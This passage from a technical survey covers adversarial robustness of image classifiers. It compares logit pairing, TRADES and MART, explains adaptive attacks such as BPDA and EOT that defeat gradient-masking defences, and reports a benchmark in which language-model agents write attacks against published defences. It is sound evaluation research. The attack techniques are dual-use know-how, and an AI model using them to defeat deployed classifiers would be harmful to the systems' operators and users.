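| MNIST | Half clean, half attacked | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| MNIST | Attacked only | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half clean, half attacked | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked only | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half clean, half attacked | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Attacked only | 16.3 | 16.5 |

With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone can produce a gap of up to about three points. Only the gains with mixed training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are larger, and each comes from one pair of training runs. When the defender trains only on attacked images, there is no sign that ALP helps, and on Tiny ImageNet it lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

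The choice of training attack mattered more than pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, mixed training with untargeted attacks and no pairing reached 17.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 13.5% for ALP with attacks on the least likely class. Adding ALP to the untargeted version raised accuracy under attack by only about two points, to 20.1%, and cut clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether ALP's remaining gains were real robustness or more masking. The CIFAR-10 gain looks more likely to be real, because 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of mixed training with ALP only from 11.5% to 10.5%. On Tiny ImageNet they lowered it from 18.7% to 13.5%, so a longer attack might well have lowered it further.

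They also trained ALP networks in which attacked images appeared only in the pairing penalty, as in the network that Engstrom and colleagues tested. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, at least as good as adversarial training without pairing. This makes sense, because cross-entropy pushes the clean logits towards the right answer and the penalty pulls the attacked logits towards the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the same method reached only 0.8%, and nobody has explained the difference. The MNIST network's loss had a local maximum at the clean image, yet the network withstood 10,000 restarts, so an odd loss surface doesn't prove that a network is weak.

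ALP may be more useful against changes that no attacker has chosen. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested a released Tiny ImageNet network fine-tuned with ALP on images with gradually changing noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Its score for how often predictions flipped as the images changed was 41% lower.

### The weak ImageNet baseline

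ALP's largest reported gain was on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, against 3.9% for mixed PGD training. The re-evaluations raised doubts about the 27.9%, but the 3.9% also seems to understate what PGD training can do. On Tiny ImageNet, under a similar ten-step attack, Mosbach and colleagues found 26.3% accuracy with pairing and 25.1% without it, a gap of 1.2 points compared with 24 on ImageNet.

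Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, provide a better baseline. Their main proposal was a component that filters noise from a network's internal features, but for comparison they also trained ordinary residual networks with PGD, without filtering or logit pairing. The budget was again 16, with random target classes.

| Network | Training | Attack steps | Accuracy (%) |
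|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (Kannan and colleagues) | Mixed PGD | up to 10 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-101 (Kannan and colleagues) | Mixed PGD with ALP | up to 10 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-101 (Xie and colleagues) | PGD | 10 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-152 (Xie and colleagues) | PGD | 10 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-152 (Xie and colleagues) | PGD | 2,000 | 39.2 |

The two ResNet-101 networks make the closest comparison, and the one without pairing did almost 20 points better. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups trained their networks differently. Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images, using 30 PGD steps, label smoothing and batches of 4,096 images instead of 1,600. The testing differed too, as Kannan and colleagues reported the worst result over several attacks, including some aimed at the least likely class. But the differences in testing are unlikely to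 explain a gap as large as the one between 3.9% and 49.7%.

The amount of computation does not seem to explain the difference either. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on 128 graphics processors for about 38 hours, or roughly 4,900 processor-hours, while Kannan and colleagues used about 7,600 processor-hours on older, slower processors. Targeted training attacks can't be the whole problem, because Xie and colleagues used them too. The most likely explanation is that Kannan and colleagues trained their PGD baseline badly, so ALP's 24-point gain is not evidence that pairing improves on well-executed adversarial training.

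Adversarial training did lower clean accuracy, from 78.9% to 62.3% for ResNet-152. Its robustness also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Qin and colleagues tested the same kind of PGD-trained network from Xie and colleagues on 1,000 images with a strong untargeted attack, and accuracy was only 6.3% at a budget of 16. A PGD-trained network of their own kept 39.7% at a budget of 4. They suspect that 16 is too large a budget for ImageNet, because the attacked images looked altered and seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes.

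## How an adaptive attacker tests a defence

Logit pairing failed against PGD when the attack ran for longer. Other defences resist PGD however long it runs, so the attacker has to study the defence and build an attack for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works, and only the threat model limits the attack.

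### The defence comes first

A white-box attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defence, but a test against a fixed attack reverses that order. In the earlier game with two classifiers and two attacks, the defender gets 50% by committing first and 70% if the attacker commits first. A designer who takes an attack from the literature, adjusts the defence until it resists, and reports the result has measured something like the 70%, although the 50% is the relevant figure against a white-box attacker.

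If the designer then patches a weakness, the old test no longer applies, and someone has to attack the patched version with full knowledge of the patch. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compare a final adaptive attack to measuring a model's accuracy on test data. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. A defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

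Adaptive attackers usually try several attacks, and they should choose the best one separately for each image. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the classifier is still correct on image x after attack a, and 0 if not. The figure to report is

mean over x of [ min over a of c(x, a) ]

and not

min over a of [ mean over x of c(x, a) ]

which is the accuracy under whichever single attack does best on average. Suppose there are 100 images, one attack fools numbers 1 to 50, and another fools numbers 31 to 90. The better attack leaves 40% accuracy, but only ten images survive both, so the correct figure is 10%.

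### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without certificates. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. The table lists the three kinds of obfuscation and the technique used against each.

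| Gradients | Cause | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful derivative, or numerical instability | Use an approximate derivative for that step |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing | Many network evaluations in a row, each feeding the next | Search over a different variable |

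The first technique is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel of 0.42 becomes 0.4, and a tiny change leaves it at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. If the loss rises with the rounded value, the attack increases the pixel's value, and once it passes 0.45 the network receives 0.5.

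One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1, cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding does better than 30%, because the encoding weakened the attack used in training and the network never learned to resist a strong one.

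The second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. A gradient computed from one random draw may be useless for the next, so EOT averages gradients over many draws to find a direction that works for most of them. Another ImageNet defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

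The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to replace each MNIST digit with a similar one that the model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave the model's own digits unchanged, so an attacker can search among them for adversarial examples. This search found some, but the real defence, which finds replacements imperfectly, altered these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

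Certain patterns in a defence's own results suggest that it is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images.

The thermometer paper contained the second of these. Examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left 80%.

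The two methods that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not disprove their claims about it. Gradient attacks worked normally on the network, fooling it on many images and failing on others, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all the warning signs. The other method combined one-step training with a penalty that kept clean and attacked logits close, much as ALP does. Its modest claims also held. It kept about 15% accuracy at half that budget, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

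The study is good evidence for adversarial training because the same people, using the same tools, had just broken most of the competing defences. However, the 47% is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques, although most of the defences had been published with an adaptive evaluation. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

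The table shows four of the thirteen defences, with CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The attacker's budget was about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, except for ensemble diversity, where it was about 2.6.

| Defence | Reported | After new attack | Flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Relied on gradients that the defence destroys |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4 | 0 | Stopped PGD after ten steps |
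| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Used a numerically unstable loss |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | Averaged failed perturbations, not gradients |

k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps about as the input changes. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. The result of 0.16% is far below what PGD training achieves alone, so the added component had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training would have provided.

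Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. It does not hide gradients, so the attackers guessed that the original attack had stopped too early. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack on the images that were still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

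The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so the result should have warned readers that the evaluation was flawed. The paper cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

An evaluator can account for a defence's randomness at the wrong stage of an attack, as happened with mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, but if the individual perturbations fail, their average usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in each step of the attack, and accuracy dropped to within 1.4 points of the same network without the defence.

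### One defence, step by step

*The Odds are Odd*, a defence from 2019, tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. It assumes that random noise disturbs the logits of an attacked image more than those of an ordinary one. For each rival class, it measures the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, then the average gap after adding noise. If the gap drops too far for any rival, it rejects the input. The invented numbers below show how this works for one rival.

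| Input | Gap | Average gap with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD example | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Smallest change that fools the network | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector accepts the ordinary image and rejects both attacks. PGD makes the network far too confident in the wrong class. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction. The designers also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the prediction robust to noise but leaves the network overconfident. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

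Tramèr and colleagues worked out an attack in four steps:

1. They split the detector's score into its two parts, the gap without noise and the gap with it, and saw that each standard attack made one of them abnormal.
2. They concluded that a successful example needs an ordinary level of confidence and an ordinary resistance to noise.
3. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², the squared distance between its logits and those of the attacked image. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten.
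4. They averaged this distance over random noise, as in EOT. The detector then caught none, which is fewer than the ordinary images it rejects by mistake.

The attacker here minimises the same squared distance as the ALP penalty, but pairs the attacked image with an image of a different class instead of with its own clean copy. Matching another class's logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, so this attack would probably fail if the detector were combined with such a network. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a better attack would succeed.

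### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. But many of the errors they found were ordinary ones, such as a bad step size or an unsuitable loss, and a program can avoid those. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

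- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the permitted region, and runs for 100 steps. At set checkpoints (the first is step 22) it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it goes back to the best point found so far.
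- **Auto-PGD with a second loss.** The same search maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again with nine target classes, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- **Square Attack.** The random search that also exposed logit squeezing gets 5,000 queries per image.

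The DLR loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The loss is −3/4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing either. The loss is positive only when the network is wrong. The formula uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have nothing to climb.

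Cross-entropy, unlike DLR, can lose its gradient when a network scales up its logits. The gradient depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes, and with logits of (400, 100, 0) the larger of these is about e^−300. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD stops moving. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with DLR.

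AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components. For 13 of them, it was more than ten percentage points lower. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the one using the DLR loss was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the strongest attack on the same network, while the one using cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

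A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-Winners Take All network with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under an attack designed for that defence, though the two results may come from different trained networks. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, call it a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Because AutoAttack is so widely used, the attacker again commits first, and designers can develop a defence against the attacks they know it will face.

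### Measuring every budget at once

AutoAttack also tests one budget at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has size 5, the image counts as robust at a budget of 4 but not at 6, so one set of runs gives accuracy at every budget. It combines several attacks by keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image.

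The procedure for dividing computation among the attacks starts by giving them none, then repeatedly adds whichever extra allocation improves the result most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. The allocations were chosen on 17 defended networks and tested on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual ℓ2 budget, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. Under ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

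The choice of budget affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that a practitioner can reject a new defence early if a small number of queries already lowers its accuracy below that of an established defence tested with many. This is a sensible way to save computation, because more queries can only lower the new defence's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the new defence is worse, because the established defence's score is also an upper bound, and an attack designed for that defence might lower it further. All the attacks are gradient-based, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't faithfully test defences that obfuscate gradients.

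### AI agents as adaptive attackers

AutoAttack does not tailor its attacks to each defence. An AI agent could automate that step by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this on 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy.

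The agent works through four tasks: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed on most of the defences before it had a usable gradient. In one case it made up a gradient for a non-differentiable step by summing the pixels, which ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the right fix for defences with obfuscated gradients that FGSM could follow but PGD could not exploit. None of the models in this first version broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

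In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the published ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two performed almost equally well on the course defences. Results on the simplified exercises were therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code.

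These figures are for 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do, since many of the failures were programming problems. But even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because the collection includes a few adversarially trained networks, and some networks of that kind keep more than half their clean accuracy under every attack tried so far.

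## Later methods that match clean and attacked outputs

ALP's reported ImageNet gains did not last, but researchers kept the idea of training a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. The best-known such method is TRADES, short for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization". Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) by splitting the error under attack into two parts and bounding each.

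### Splitting the error under attack

A classifier that gets an attacked input wrong either misclassifies the clean input too, or classifies the clean input correctly but has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. No input falls into both groups, so

error under attack = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary.

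Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the clean inputs. It has no boundary to cross, so its error under attack is also 50%.

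Both parts are counts of mistakes, which gradient descent can't reduce directly, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth losses. Take two classes and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. Let φ be a loss that is never negative, falls as its argument rises, and is at least 1 at zero, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)). The bound on the boundary error then takes three steps:

1. If an attacker can flip the prediction, some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), so f(x)f(x′) is at most zero.
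2. For any λ > 0, φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is then at least 1.
3. The average over all inputs of the largest such value is therefore at least the share of inputs that the attacker can flip, which includes the boundary error.

An earlier theorem bounds the clean error in terms of the ordinary loss, φ(y·f(x)), and TRADES minimises the sum of this loss and a boundary term. The boundary term doesn't contain the label, so a defender can also compute it on unlabelled images.

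Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller bound would hold for every distribution and classifier, but the bound can be loose in practice. When they trained a network to tell 1s from 3s on MNIST, the measured error was about 0.006 and the bound exceeded it by less than 0.007, making the bound roughly twice as large as the error.

### The TRADES loss and its weight

With more than two classes, the loss compares the clean probabilities p(x) with the attacked ones. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, write it with the KL divergence, which gives

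cross-entropy(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where x′ ranges over the permitted changes to x and β stands for 1/λ. To find x′, the defender runs PGD on the divergence instead of on the classification loss. The divergence is zero at the clean image and has no gradient there, so the attack starts from a copy with a little random noise. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked probabilities first in the divergence, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

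The theorem doesn't cover this version. Zhang and colleagues describe their extension to many classes as a heuristic, and they used the cross-entropy between the clean probabilities p and the attacked probabilities q:

−Σ p_k ln q_k = KL(p ‖ q) − Σ p_k ln p_k

If the attack changes the predicted class, the left-hand side is at least ln 2, so a low average would limit how many predictions an attacker can flip. The KL divergence, however, can be close to zero even when the prediction changes. For example, if the clean probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the attacked ones are 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008. This may matter little in practice because the first term of the loss discourages near-ties on clean images, but the KL term alone gives no upper bound on the boundary error.

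The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training, while a very large β pushes training towards a network that gives the same output for every input. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at a budget of about 8 on the 255 scale. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| β | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
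|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced accuracy on clean images by 4. Raising β from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under attack and reduced clean accuracy by another 5.

### Results in 2019 and under AutoAttack

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. When Zhang and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, to 56.4%. The same change had lowered the accuracy of one of Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed networks by 11 points. TRADES was the basis of the winning entry in a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

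Liu and colleagues later retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 and a wider, 32-layer network. It includes MART, a successor to TRADES.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.3 | 50.3 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-18 | ALP | 79.7 | 52.4 | 46.1 |
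| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.4 | 53.6 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 81.9 | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| Wide | PGD | 86.9 | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| Wide | ALP | 84.2 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| Wide | TRADES | 82.1 | 55.1 | 50.4 |
| Wide | MART | 81.6 | 56.4 | 49.6 |

TRADES still beats PGD training, but by about two points instead of nearly ten. Rice and colleagues found that part of the original lead came from early stopping. The ResNet-18 figures here are for each method's best epoch. At the end of training, TRADES had 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training had 41.4%, so TRADES also shows less robust overfitting.

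ALP does surprisingly well in these tests, coming within a point of TRADES under AutoAttack on the wide network, with higher clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained it against a ten-step untargeted attack and included the classification loss on attacked images. The ALP network that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained without that loss.

### Why TRADES lasted and ALP did not

The methods differ in several ways:

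| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Clean and attacked images | Clean images only |
| Outputs matched | Logits | Probabilities |
| Measure of difference | Squared distance | KL divergence |
| Purpose of the training attack | To cause a misclassification | To maximise the divergence |

Suppose a clean image has logits (4, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The two penalties can rank attacked copies in opposite orders:

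| Attacked logits | Prediction | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 0 | Wrong | 8 | 1.06 |
| 4, 1, −3 | Correct | 9 | 0.035 |
| 8, 2, 0 | Correct | 17 | 0.145 |

ALP gives its smallest penalty to the only copy that fools the network. For small changes d_k in the logits, the KL divergence is approximately

½ Σ p_k (d_k − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average change, weighted by the probabilities. A class with a probability near zero hardly counts, whereas ALP gives every class equal weight. On ImageNet, most of the 1,000 logits belong to classes that the network has already all but ruled out.

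Logits can still be a good target in other settings. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one. The usual method divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Kim, Oh and colleagues show that the KL divergence acts more like logit matching as the temperature rises. In their experiments, matching the logits directly worked better than using the KL divergence.

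The choice of perturbation is a more plausible explanation. TRADES searches for the permitted change that moves the output most, then trains the network to reduce that movement. ALP penalises the logit distance at a point found by an attack with a different objective, so the logits may move much further elsewhere in the permitted region. This matters most when the attacked image appears only in the pairing penalty, as it did in the network that Engstrom and colleagues broke. TRADES also uses the attacked image only in its penalty, but its attack is designed to maximise that penalty.

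A comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They trained a network with an earlier method that matches the outputs for a clean image and a copy with random noise. Its accuracy was 94.6% on clean images but only 0.15% under PGD, so matching outputs on unoptimised perturbations gave almost no protection. However, ALP's good results in the tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that the training attack may not have to maximise the penalty, provided it is strong. None of these experiments changes one ingredient at a time. The original TRADES paper also included a 1,000-step test, which left less room for later tests to lower the method's reported accuracy.

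### Changing the weights or the target

MART, proposed in 2020, gives more weight to images that the network finds difficult even without an attack. In the version that *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses, its loss is

BCE(x′, y) + 6 · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The divergence has a weight of 0.36 when p_y(x) is 0.94 and 4.8 when it is 0.20. TRADES with β = 6 would use a weight of 6 for both. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) notes that the weighted divergence is large for misclassified images and small for correctly classified ones.

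One problem with this weighting is that if the clean prediction is wrong, matching the attacked output to it pulls the attacked output towards the wrong answer. MART relies on its first term to counteract this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, MART beat TRADES on both CIFAR-10 networks under 20-step PGD but lost to it on both under the stronger AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, MART led by 0.2 and 0.4 points under AutoAttack.

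Other methods avoid the problem by matching the attacked output to a better target than the clean output. UIAT (2023) uses the output for an inverse adversarial example, which is the image changed within the budget to make the network more confident in the right class. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that the extra confidence often comes from the background. In maps of each pixel's influence on the prediction, the most influential pixels shifted from the object to its surroundings, although such maps are only a rough guide to how a network makes predictions.

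Luo and colleagues cut the backgrounds out of ImageNet photographs and found that accuracy dropped sharply for some classes but hardly changed, or rose, for others. Removing every background would therefore hurt accuracy on some classes, so their method, HICAT, instead estimates whether each image's background is helpful or misleading and adjusts the target logits accordingly.

*D2R* (2025) trains a network so that its output on an attacked image matches a separate guide network's output on the clean image. The loss combines KL divergence, chosen for its sensitivity to small changes in probability, with squared error, chosen to measure the overall deviation.

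### Matching the relative size of logits

Liu and colleagues think ALP's absolute matching is too strict because clean and attacked images come from very different distributions. Their alternative divides each logit vector by its length before comparing them:

(1 − p_y(x)) · ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖ ‖²

They add this penalty, with a weight of 5, to the cross-entropy on attacked images. The squared distance equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two logit vectors. In the three-class example, (8, 2, 0) now has a squared distance of 0 because it points in the same direction as (4, 1, 0), and the copy that fools the network has one of 0.52. But adding 5 to every logit gives a squared distance of 0.29, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

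The table compares the two kinds of matching on ResNet-18 without the parameter averaging that Liu and colleagues also propose. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.3 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | 79.7 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative size | 84.8 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 58.5 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALP | 57.3 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative size | 58.9 | 24.8 |

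Relative matching avoids ALP's loss of clean accuracy, which was 4.5 points on CIFAR-10. Its benefit over PGD training with no penalty is small, at 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100. The experiment also doesn't show that normalising the logits is what helped. The new penalty, like MART's, includes a factor of 1 − p_y(x), which makes the penalty almost zero for images that the network already classifies confidently. That factor alone might have preserved clean accuracy.

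*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compares logits by angle. Its method adds a small module that can weaken or strengthen selected signals inside the network. When the module weakens those signals, a contrastive loss pulls the attacked logits towards the clean ones and away from the logits produced when the module strengthens the signals. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the complete method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but the gain under AutoAttack, a stronger test, was less than a third as large, from 44.3% to 47.3%.

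### Learning new attacks over time

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use logit matching for a different purpose. They consider a defender who deploys a network trained against one kind of attack and must adapt it when researchers publish others. Retraining from scratch takes a long time, while fine-tuning on the new attack can undo the protection against the old one. They add a penalty on the largest logit distance:

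λ · (1/m) · Σ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

This measures distance between logits, as ALP does, but looks for the perturbation that maximises the penalty, as TRADES does.

The motivation is a bound on how much worse a network can do against one attack than another. Let x_1 and x_2 be the results of two attacks on x, and suppose the loss changes by at most M times any change in the logits. Then

loss(x_1) − loss(x_2) ≤ M · ‖f(x_1) − f(x_2)‖ ≤ M · ( ‖f(x_1) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x_2) − f(x)‖ )

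If neither attack can move the logits far, the network's losses under the two attacks must be similar. The full theorem takes the largest distance that each attack can move the logits, averages it over a sample of images and adds a term for sampling error.

The bound gives no guarantee against an attack that the defender hasn't seen, because it depends on the logit distance under that attack, which training may not have reduced. It also applies to a smooth loss and not directly to accuracy, because a tiny change in the logits can make a correct prediction wrong, so no finite M works for a count of errors.

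Dai and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it on StAdv, an attack that slightly distorts the image's geometry. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Stage | Penalty | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ℓ2 training | No | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 |
| After ℓ2 training | Yes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| After fine-tuning on StAdv | No | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
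| After fine-tuning on StAdv | Yes | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 |

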